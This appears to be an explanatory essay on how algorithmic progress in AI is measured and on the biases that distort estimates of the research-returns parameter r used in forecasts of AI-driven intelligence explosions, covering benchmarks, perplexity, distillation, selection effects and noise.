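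Forecasters often use the historical value of r to predict progress when hardware is fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what happens if AI takes over AI research while hardware stays the same. Its main evidence is an r of 1.4 for image recognition from 2012 to 2022, when researchers were getting more hardware every year.

The difference in r matters even when both values are below 1. One illustration in the 2025 report assumes that automation shortens the first doubling of software efficiency to a month and that researchers don't get in one another's way. With r at 0.95, efficiency would grow about 1,100-fold in the first year. With r at 0.50, it would grow 13-fold, because each doubling would take twice as long as the one before.

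The measure of algorithmic progress also affects proposals to regulate AI. Forethought discusses a draft treaty that would limit training runs to 10^24 operations. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so they also want to restrict research on algorithms. At that rate, the requirement would fall 243-fold in five years. If algorithmic efficiency instead doubles every 13 months, as estimated at a constant 10^18 operations, the requirement would fall about 25-fold, and the limit would stay effective much longer without any restriction on research.

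Another plan, AI 2040, would let training runs grow from 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. A forecast for that plan should include the gains from scale. If researchers found a design whose advantage over the Transformer grew with compute as fast as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, that advantage would grow about 125-fold over this range, and labs would almost certainly notice it.

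## Does progress on one benchmark stand for progress in general?

Progress on one benchmark doesn't reliably stand for progress in general, because the measured gain depends on what the test measures. The compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. The compute needed for a given score on an index of 38 benchmarks seems to have fallen about sixfold a year, and one way of fitting the data gives twentyfold. But the broad rate may not be the right one for estimating r, because the loop in which AI improves AI depends on the ability to do AI research, which may improve much faster than other abilities.

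### A loss, an exam and an index

The time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues offer this fall as a simple way to measure A. GPT-2's loss is about the narrowest target in use, and they add that a fuller measure would include abilities beyond text prediction.

Anson Ho's comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, in the Epoch AI newsletter, uses MMLU, a broad exam with about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Ho used the relationship between MMLU scores and pretraining compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate roughly how much compute a model built like GPT-3 would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score. He estimates that the compute needed for a given score fell 2- to 5-fold a year, which compounds to between about 30-fold and 3,000-fold over the five years between the two models.

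Any single exam soon becomes too easy to separate the best models, so a long record needs several. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, devised the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the scores they would have had if every model had taken every test. To link the tests, they assume that each model has a single level of capability, C, and each benchmark a single level of difficulty, D:

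score = S(α × (C − D))

S is the logistic function, as in the equation for image recognition, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 4, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model half a unit below it scores 12%.

This lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model X scores 88% on an old test and model Y scores 12% on a new one, and α is 4 for both tests. A third model took both and scored 98% on the old test and 50% on the new one. By the equation, its capability is one unit above the old test's difficulty and equal to the new test's, so the new test is one unit harder. X's capability is half a unit above the old test's difficulty and Y's is half a unit below the new test's, so X and Y are equally capable.

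The equation works equally well if all the capabilities and difficulties shift together or stretch together. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models have gained about 0.55 a year. The published ECI uses the same method on a more readable scale, with scores currently in the 160s.

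### Reading efficiency off the index

To get algorithmic efficiency from the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues relate a model's capability to its training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from multiplying compute by e (about 2.7), and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

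Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in algorithms. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes built to the same recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the best models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The gain is therefore exp(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year.

The estimate is very sensitive to k, which divides the exponent. The second Llama generation gives a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold gain, while the third gives a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the 20-fold figure but found no strong reason to discard it, so their full range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

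They also regressed capability on compute and date together, using ordinary least squares, which gave 20-fold. In that fit, capability at fixed compute rose by 0.37 a year, so the implied k is about 0.12. Combining 0.37 with the average k from the Llama models would give only ninefold. So most of the difference between 6-fold and 20-fold comes from k, or how much of the improvement they credit to compute. As in the 2024 study of language models, the regression can't easily separate the effects of compute and algorithms.

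Leaving out the date has the opposite effect. Estimating k from all models with known compute, whatever their date, gave 0.22, because some of the benefit of newer algorithms was attributed to compute. The gain fell to 2.7-fold a year, almost the same as the rate for GPT-2's loss.

| Target | How the researchers estimated the gain | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's loss | Training time in 2019 and in 2026 | 2.5-fold | None given |
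| MMLU | GPT-3 compared with gpt-oss-20b | No single figure | 2 to 5 |
| Index | k from all models, ignoring date | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Index | k from Llama models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Index | Compute and date in one regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |

The main index estimates also use models from 2023 onwards, while the other two start in 2019 and 2020, so part of the difference in rates could be a real acceleration. The table alone therefore can't show that a broad target gives faster progress than a narrow one. Comparisons of loss and index scores for the same models are better evidence.

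### What text prediction misses

In November 2026 OpenAI published its own loss figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that AI developers should use perplexity as a shared measure when they set safety limits on new models. He believes that most of what a modern model can do comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data, and that later stages of training mainly harness those abilities.

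*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

Loss can miss large improvements in a model. The blogger TheZvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, although they came out nearly three years apart. People who have used both can tell that GPT-5.2 is far better. TheZvi concludes that, apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training, the training that follows the text-prediction stage.

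Anthropic replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison behind Kaplan's objection, which uses Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

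| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models, meaning it has the lowest loss, but it has only the third-highest score. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan describes loss as a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

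A rough conversion shows how much progress a loss-based measure can miss. Cunningham and colleagues' elasticity of 6.5 means that the index rises about 4.5 points for each doubling of effective compute. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 therefore equals almost five doublings, or about a 30-fold increase in effective compute. A researcher who tracked only the compute needed to reach a given loss would have recorded none of it. The conversion mixes Anthropic's index with a slope from Epoch AI's, and it doesn't subtract the extra compute that o1 and o3 used in reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

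Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted each model's ECI score to its release date and its perplexity before post-training. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year. Perplexity therefore did not capture about half of the progress on the index.

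By the same conversion, 6.9 points a year is a 2.9-fold yearly gain in effective compute. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study found a 2.8-fold yearly gain for pretraining. Multiplying the two gives about eightfold, close to Ho's best guess of tenfold for all training. The agreement is loose because some of the 2.9-fold gain must come from larger reinforcement-learning runs, which would count as compute rather than efficiency, and because the pretraining estimate ends in 2023.

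### The text and the way it is split

Loss also depends on the text used to measure it, and OpenAI used code from its own software. Toby Ord objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other writing. Ivanov's data somewhat ease this concern, because perplexity on mixtures of web text, code and other material gave nearly the same result. Individual collections didn't always agree as well.

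Models also process text in pieces called tokens, and newer models often use longer ones. Suppose one model splits a page into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another into 225 tokens with an average loss of 1.00. Both have a total loss of 225, so they predict the page equally well, but the second looks worse per token. Ivanov corrected for this. TheZvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Since each lab uses its own data and units, Kaplan compares only the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves.

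*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model with lower perplexity can make more mistakes, even on the same text. For example, suppose a test has ten questions with two possible answers each. One model gives the right answer a probability of 51% on nine questions and 49% on the tenth, so it gets nine right and has a perplexity of 1.97. Another gives the right answer a probability of 90% on eight questions and 40% on two, so it gets eight right but has a perplexity of 1.31. The second model has lower perplexity because it is more confident when it is right, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

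### Training data aimed at the test

Exams have the opposite weakness, because a lab can choose training data that suits them. Suppose one page in twenty of a web collection helps with an exam. A model trained only on those pages can see as many of them with a twentieth of the compute. Measured by exam score, training might then appear up to twenty times more efficient, although the algorithm hasn't changed and the model is worse at predicting ordinary web text.

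Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that most algorithmic progress is progress in data of this kind. Ho, writing in the Epoch AI newsletter, finds the argument strongest on synthetic data, which AI models write for training. Millidge's example is Phi, a series of models trained on such data. Labs have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text that targets the tasks they care about. Ho accepts that this explains much of the measured gain but is not convinced that it explains all of it.

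Training data aimed at a useful skill are a real improvement, and the benchmark is misleading only when the score rises more than the skill. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this by dividing recent benchmarks into nine on which a leading lab had published a score and ten on which none had. They then estimated every model's capability separately from each group. If labs were training for the tests they report, models should look more capable on the first group.

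It did, by 0.12 units, or a little over a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier. But random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, and the average p-value was 0.22. The effect could still matter, because with k at 0.168, a difference of 0.12 is equivalent to about a doubling of compute. If it had all built up within one year and affected the whole index, the sixfold rate would fall to about threefold. The test is also weak, because a lab can train for a kind of task without publishing a score on it.

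Progress can speed up on some benchmarks and not on others. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, other measures had sped up, but an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, had kept rising in a straight line. Models taking WeirdML get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work under such tight limits. On the full ECI, by contrast, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

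### Compute missing from the count

An efficiency estimate is too high if it leaves out some of the compute that went into the model. Distillation is the clearest case. DistilBERT's gain of about 33-fold counts only its own training, which took 3 units of compute for every 100 used to train the larger model. Counting both models gives 103 units against 100, so there is no gain. If ten small models learn from the same large one, each one's share of the total is 13 units and the gain is nearly eightfold.

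Any of these figures can be right, depending on the question. A company that already owns the large model saves 97% of the compute when it trains a small one, but its best model does not improve.

Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate. Including those models lowered the gain only slightly, from about sixfold to about fivefold. This doesn't settle how much distillation matters, since labs often don't disclose it. Ho, Denain and colleagues think that even o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5, and that many recent models trained on synthetic text generated with an amount of compute that only the labs know.

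Post-training causes a similar problem. Ho says that no available estimate fully captures improvements at this stage, because labs publish too little about the compute they use for it. A measure based on loss understates progress because it misses these improvements altogether, while a measure based on benchmark scores may overstate progress by including the improvements but omitting the compute that produced them.

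Epoch AI judged in August 2025 that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimated gain of up to tenfold. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and another 100 for reinforcement learning, and the new model does as well as an old-style model trained with 1,000 units. The gain is tenfold if only pretraining compute counts, but fivefold if all 200 units count. A lab that used little reinforcement learning for its first reasoning model would have a gain closer to tenfold even with all its compute counted, but that rate would not last once it began to scale up reinforcement learning.

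### Narrow and broad capability

All these problems matter less if r doesn't need to describe progress in general. Cunningham and colleagues divide capability into a narrow part that helps improve algorithms and a broad part that helps with the rest of the economy. Only the narrow part belongs in the feedback loop. A model that gets better at finding faster training methods speeds up the next round of research even if it gets no better at law or nursing.

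They acknowledge that the division is oversimplified. A real acceleration would probably extend to other work whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and much of programming, and some of the progress might eventually spread further.

Progress could therefore accelerate in AI research and slow down elsewhere. The earlier condition for acceleration was (1 − β) + λφ > 1, where φ is the response of research effort to algorithmic efficiency. Broad capability accelerates only if

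(1 − β) + λφ + η > 1

where η (eta) is the percentage change in broad capability's response to A when A rises by 1%. Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2 and η is −0.3. Each doubling of A makes A grow about 15% faster, because 2^0.2 is 1.15. It also weakens broad capability's response to A by about 19%. The growth of broad capability therefore falls by about 7% with each doubling, even as algorithms improve faster and faster.

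Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Larger training runs and better algorithms might be enough for superhuman work on algorithms, while other skills would need data that nobody has collected.

A narrow measure may therefore be better than a broad one for estimating r, provided that it tracks research ability. GPT-2's loss is narrow, but it measures text prediction, and MMLU mostly tests knowledge. Among public measures, tests of long programming and machine-learning projects probably come closest to tracking research ability.

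The choice of benchmarks already affects which model looks best. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a version built from mathematics benchmarks, but on a version built from software engineering benchmarks it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's internal index gives more weight to programming and that Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale. Todd considers Anthropic's index better for spotting signs of a feedback loop.

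The choice of index also affects the estimate of loop strength. With r at 1 and an elasticity of 6.5, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that gain is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

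Suppose a programming index had risen by only 10 points over the same period. The fourfold improvement would then be about 14% per point, which looks much closer to the 15% threshold. But a doubling of effective compute would probably also raise the programming index by fewer points, so the threshold would have to be recalculated from that index before it could be compared with the 14%.

Doing well on research tests is also not the same as contributing to research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI systems speed up AI development. Kaplan wants labs to measure this speedup directly, alongside an index of what models can do after post-training.

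A measure can also be too narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary steps, where total compute is the sum of what each step uses. If each step uses 50 units and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold overall gain. A researcher who measured only the improved step would record 3.3 doublings of efficiency, compared with 0.9 for the whole process, and for the same research effort would get an r almost four times as large. Further work on that step could never bring the total below 50 units.

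### Matching effort to results

Once the output is narrow, the input has to be narrow too. If a lab's progress in pretraining is the numerator of r, then the effort that goes into pretraining belongs in the denominator. Using total research effort does no harm if pretraining always gets the same share, because the part and the whole then grow at the same rate. The error comes from changes in the share:

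measured r = true r × (g_I + g_share) / g_I

Here g_I is the growth rate of total effort and g_share is the growth rate of the share that goes to the measured kind of research. If the share is shrinking, g_share is negative and the measured r is too low.

For example, suppose a lab's research effort rises from 100 units to 300 in a year, while pretraining's share falls from 80% to 60%. Pretraining effort rises from 80 units to 180, or 2.25-fold. If pretraining becomes 2.5 times as efficient, its r is ln 2.5 / ln 3, or 0.83, with total effort as the input, and ln 2.5 / ln 2.25, or 1.13, with pretraining effort as the input. Post-training effort rises sixfold, from 20 units to 120. If post-training research makes models three times as efficient, its r is 1 with total effort as the input and 0.61 with post-training effort.

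This is probably close to what happened after 2023, when labs moved much of their attention to reasoning. Combining a loss-based measure of output with the growth of whole labs would therefore tend to make r too low, and combining a benchmark-based measure with a count of pretraining researchers would tend to make it too high. Erdil and colleagues avoided most of this problem in their estimate for image recognition by counting people who published on computer vision rather than all AI researchers. But some ideas that improved vision models must have come from people working on other things.

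A matched pair still gives r for only one line of research. In the example, the gains in pretraining and post-training multiply, so overall efficiency rises 7.5-fold while total effort triples. Dividing the doublings of efficiency by the doublings of effort gives an r of 1.83, which is higher than either of the separate values because the same year's total effort produced both sets of doublings. Estimating r for the whole loop therefore requires measuring output across every stage of training and counting all the effort that went into those stages.

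Data purchases are easy to leave out of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort as an average of the growth in staff, experimental compute and the compute for running AI researchers, weighted by a lab's spending on each. Their model treats training data as a separate input to capability, but benchmark scores include the gains from that data. If the measure of progress includes gains from purchased data, spending on that data should count as research effort. Leaving it out makes r too high when that spending grows faster than the rest.

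AI labour is a newer source of mismatch. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. That is about 9 a year in natural logarithms, fast enough for even a small budget item to raise the average growth rate substantially. If coding assistants made up 5% of spending and everything else tripled yearly, research effort would be growing about 4.5-fold a year. An output that triples every year would then give an r of 0.73 instead of 1. Cunningham and colleagues keep the tripling figure for effort, partly because their estimate of algorithmic progress also dates from before the surge.

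## Which benchmarks, models and improvements enter the record?

The record consists mostly of successes. It covers fields with good data, benchmarks that still distinguish between models, models with known training compute, and published improvements. Most of this selection makes algorithmic progress look faster than it was, which raises estimates of r, the returns to AI research. The main bias in the other direction comes from methods that labs keep secret.

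### Fields with usable data

To estimate r for a field, economists need one series for its progress and another for the research behind it. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who published estimates for several fields in 2020, looked into many more cases than they could use. They reported "the cases in which we felt most confident", as they put it in a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote. They gave up on the price of light, for example, because they didn't know how to count all the research behind electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs, LEDs and the other advances that made light cheaper.

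Leaving out such cases was sensible. Counting only research on light bulbs, for example, would have missed much of the effort and overestimated r. But the remaining cases are not a random sample. People tend to keep long records of things that improve, such as computer chips, and rarely of fields where years of effort produced no progress. Estimates from well-documented fields are therefore probably too high for research in general, though nobody knows by how much.

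Statistical tests can add to this bias. Erdil and colleagues argue that a measure of research input should at least predict progress better than the assumption that effort has no effect (λ = 0), but they find that often no available measure does. If researchers reported only the fields that passed this test, they would include some where effort and progress rose together by chance, so their estimates of λ, and therefore of r, would be too high on average.

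### Which tests last and which scores count

Benchmarks soon become too easy to separate the best models, so researchers replace them with harder ones. The replacements introduce bias because they tend to measure whatever developers are currently working on. Recent indices include tests of agents, which use software tools over many steps. Older models fail these tests partly because hardly anybody trained models for such tasks in 2023. The compute they would have needed to catch up therefore looks enormous, even if a little extra training with the old methods would have closed much of the gap. The Epoch Capabilities Index links old tests to new ones through models tested on both, but this doesn't remove the bias. An index of only old tests would have the opposite fault, because it would miss new abilities.

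Researchers also choose the score to track after some model has reached it, because they can't measure how fast the required compute falls for a score that no model has achieved. The halving times that Erdil and Besiroglu found for image recognition correspond to yearly gains of 2.9-fold at 60% accuracy, 4.7-fold at 84% and roughly 250,000-fold at 88%. With research input tripling every year, r would be about 1 at the lowest score and 11 at the highest. The highest score is close to the best that any network had achieved, and older methods can barely reach it with any amount of compute, so small improvements in method look like huge savings in compute.

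Ho and colleagues warn in their 2024 study of language models that researchers may also have adopted more favourable evaluation schemes over time, which would make progress look too fast. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) found that running the test text through a model as one continuous stream, instead of 64 parallel ones, lowered perplexity by 0.3 without any change in training. Averaging over many randomised runs would have lowered it by about another 0.4, but would have taken a thousand times as much computation.

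### Catching up and moving the frontier

Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate for MIRI applies the fixed-threshold method to models from 2023 to 2025. Scher draws a separate line through the models with the least training compute at each of several score levels, five points apart on an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median gain is 16-fold a year, which would make r about 2.5 if research input tripled annually. Giving more weight to the better-documented levels produces an average of 57-fold. Scher's overall guess, which also draws on other studies, is 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

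Each line passes through only a few models, and the results vary widely. Epoch AI points out that one of Scher's levels gives a 30,000-fold gain per year.

One critic argued that the results depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers, Meta and xAI, used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If such a model is the first to reach a score, an ordinary model that later reaches it with less compute looks like a breakthrough. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute, although nobody had discovered a much better algorithm in that week.

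But these two models have little effect on the overall result. When Scher left them out, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted this and predicted that required compute would fall roughly 13-fold over the following year, compared with Scher's prediction of 20-fold. The critic still thinks such numbers overstate real progress, because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks.

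Errors in the compute estimates also affect the line, because it follows the models with the least compute and so picks out any whose compute has been underestimated. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates as high as 200-fold a year because the figures for a couple of models were wrong.

Random errors in compute estimates can create a false trend. Suppose estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The lowest of 5 estimates is then about 2.2 times too low on average, and the lowest of 20 is about 3.6 times too low. If the number of models at a given score grows from 5 to 20, the least compute on record appears to fall 1.6-fold without any progress.

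Missing models can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction. OpenAI's o1 came out before Grok 3 and performed at a similar level, probably with less compute, but it isn't in the data because OpenAI has not published how much it used. Including o1 would probably have lowered the starting point and made measured progress slower. But efficient models are also missing from the later years, and including those would make progress look faster.

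Grok 3 fits a case Whitfill described, in which labs with weaker methods use more compute, which makes progress look faster than it is. Besides experiments, Whitfill suggests looking for an event that changed how much compute labs used without affecting the quality of their algorithms. A late delivery of chips might be one example.

Even with perfect data, this method would measure what Scher calls catch-up progress, or how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the best model a lab can train. Catch-up can be faster because followers can train on the first model's outputs, know that the goal is reachable and may have learned how the first lab did it. But frontier progress could be faster if extra compute helps less and less at the frontier, because matching even a modest improvement in the best model may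 then take an enormous amount of compute.

A runaway loop depends on frontier progress. Suppose a lab trains the best model in the world with 100 units of compute. A year later, a competitor matches it with 6 units by training on its outputs. Meanwhile, the best new model anyone can train with 100 units is as good as last year's methods would have produced with 300. Catch-up progress is then almost 17-fold and frontier progress is threefold. If research input tripled over the same year, r is about 2.6 when calculated from catch-up progress and 1 when calculated from frontier progress. The catch-up rate is still the right one for predicting how soon smaller groups will be able to copy a dangerous capability.

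Ho, Denain and colleagues used both kinds of measurement to check their main estimate of sixfold a year. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed capability fell 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a central estimate of about 10-fold. They also estimated that the capability achievable with a fixed amount of compute, a measure closer to frontier progress, rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year. If each unit is worth as much compute as in their main estimate, that is a gain of 1.8-fold to about 14,000-fold a year. Both ranges are too wide to show which kind of progress is faster.

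### Improvements and their baselines

Some estimates of algorithmic progress multiply together the gains from a list of known improvements. Researchers seldom publish a change that made no difference, so the list contains mostly successes. The list biases r because the published successes often look better than they are. Omitting the failures doesn't itself bias r, because a failed idea adds nothing to algorithmic efficiency and research input already includes the effort spent on it.

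One reason is that inventors tend to tune their own design more carefully than the older one they compare it with. Melis and colleagues checked this for the recurrent networks of the time by tuning three designs automatically, with thousands of trial runs, and comparing the results on Penn Treebank. The networks in the table have 24 to 28 million parameters, and lower perplexity is better.

| Design | Perplexity in earlier papers | Perplexity after tuning |
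|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Network found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. The other two improved less, probably because their inventors had already tuned them well. The LSTM's lead is unlikely to be luck, because retraining the same network from different random starting points changed perplexity by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable.

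Overall progress remained even though the newer designs lost their advantage, because a perplexity of 58.3 is better than 64.0 whether it comes from a new design or better tuning. Weak baselines therefore distort a list of improvements much more than they distort a comparison between the best systems of two years.

Gundlach and colleagues took most of their LSTM's settings from the 2017 recipe of Melis and colleagues. This makes the comparison with Transformers fairer, but it means that their measurement of progress since 2012 starts from a network that already benefits from five years of improvements in LSTM training. The measurement therefore probably leaves out some progress.

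In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) at Google ran a similar check on the Transformer. They rebuilt dozens of published modifications in one code base and tested them with the same settings, in models of roughly 223 million parameters. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped tended to be minor changes, to need more parameters or time, or to come from the code base the team was using. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

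*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer modifications and larger models. The team trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each of 19 modifications and compared average scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. Six modifications beat the baseline by more than random variation would usually produce, six did worse, and seven made no clear difference.

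With 19 comparisons, some apparent successes are likely to be luck. If none of the modifications had any effect and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success would be 62%. After correcting for this, Zhao and colleagues were left with two improvements. All three attempts to train a 3-billion-parameter model with one of them failed.

More encouragingly, Zhao and colleagues also successfully trained seven of the more promising modifications at the larger size, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. But they compared all seven with a single baseline run, so an unusually low score on that run would have made every modification look good. The best modification at the smaller size also came sixth out of seven at the larger one.

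Both studies used the same settings for every modification, which puts methods that need their own settings at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues reply that tuning seldom makes a failing method succeed. When Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one modification, 23 still did worse than the ordinary Transformer. The size of the models tested is a more serious limitation. A modification that helps only in very large models would fail at 3 billion parameters, and the inventors of two of the failed methods reported gains in much larger models.

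### Progress from noise alone

Picking the best of many noisy results can create the appearance of progress when there is none. Suppose researchers try 20 changes to a training method, none of which has any effect, and each measurement of efficiency has a random error with a standard deviation of 10%. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best change appears to raise efficiency by about 19%.

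The researchers publish that change, adopt it and try 20 more. After ten rounds, the published gains multiply to 1.187^10, or about 5.5-fold, although the method's efficiency has not changed. If the ten rounds took five years and research input tripled every year, r would appear to be about 0.31 when the true value is zero.

In practice some changes help, but the best result still overstates the gain. Suppose the true effects also vary, with a standard deviation of 5%, and the measurement error is still 10%. The best of 20 changes then appears to raise efficiency by about 21%, but its real gain is on average only about 4%. After ten rounds, the published gain is 6.7-fold, while the real gain is 1.5-fold.

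An error of 10% seems realistic for models of the size that Zhao and colleagues trained. They trained the baseline three times from different random starting points, and the average score had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. The baseline with 3 billion parameters took about 2.5 times as much compute as the smaller one and scored 1.6 points higher. At that rate, 0.21 points corresponds to about 13% more compute. This conversion is rough because it relies on a single run of the larger model and because both models trained on the same amount of text.

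Zhao and colleagues consider gains below about 0.5 points to be within the range of random variation. By the same conversion, a 0.5-point gain is equivalent to 1.3 times as much compute. Many real improvements are no larger than that, so one run of each model is often not enough to distinguish a useful change from a lucky one.

Useless changes don't improve the final model, so the illusion disappears when researchers compare whole systems. In the example, training the first and last versions of the method would take the same compute. The fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2 is therefore better evidence of progress than the total from multiplying published gains together.

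### Gains that don't multiply

Real improvements can also yield a smaller gain together than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of four changes to the Transformer since 2017 by undoing them one at a time in a modern model. The four gains multiply to 3.55-fold, but the measured gain from all four together was 1.33-fold. When the switch from LSTMs to Transformers is included, the product is 21.7-fold and the measured total is 7.9-fold.

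Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the four changes. Dividing the totals by the gains from those changes leaves about sixfold for the switch itself, whether the gains are multiplied or measured together. The combined gain is 3.0 doublings and the multiplied gain is 4.4, so an r based on the multiplied figure would be about one and a half times too high.

Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably work worse there than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Testing one old part at a time in a modern system therefore makes each modern part look more valuable than it was. The size of the effect is uncertain. Lines fitted to models of many sizes gave the 1.33-fold gain, while individual training runs gave 2.7-fold, which is much closer to the product.

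The problem is probably larger for improvements after the main training run, where the separate gains are larger. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed methods such as teaching a model to use a web browser, asking it to reason step by step, and having a second model choose the best of many answers. Most methods had compute-equivalent gains above 5-fold, and some above 20-fold. Epoch AI puts the usual range at 5-fold to 30-fold.

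These gains can't all multiply, because thirteen methods worth fivefold each would together give a gain of more than a billion-fold. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gain from using several methods on the same task is much lower than the product of their separate gains, but few studies report both separate and combined results.

The tests were not a random selection either. Davidson and colleagues took their data from the papers that introduced the methods, and inventors have a reason to report the tests on which their method does best. The gain can vary greatly with the test. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human demonstrations and ratings, had a gain of more than 3,900-fold on human ratings of how well it followed instructions, which its training optimised. The gain was more than 130-fold on a few standard language tests, and there was little or no gain on many others.

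A large compute-equivalent gain can also mean that compute hardly helps on a particular test. Suppose a new method adds 6 points to a score. If ten times as much compute also adds 6 points, the method is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. If ten times as much compute adds only 2 points, the same method is equivalent to a thousandfold increase. Davidson and colleagues note that inventors are more likely to publish a comparison with larger models when it makes their method look good. Calculating a compute-equivalent gain requires such a comparison, so the methods that look best in one are the most likely to enter the record.

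### Methods that labs keep secret

Secret methods bias the record in the other direction. Gundlach and colleagues tested only well-known changes, and they acknowledge that labs may have made important ones that few outsiders know about. They suggest that a long tail of such improvements could explain part of the 6.5-fold gap between their reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023 and the estimate by Ho and colleagues. If these improvements explained the whole gap, they would contribute a factor of about 1.19 a year, and r would be about 0.16 higher with research input tripling annually.

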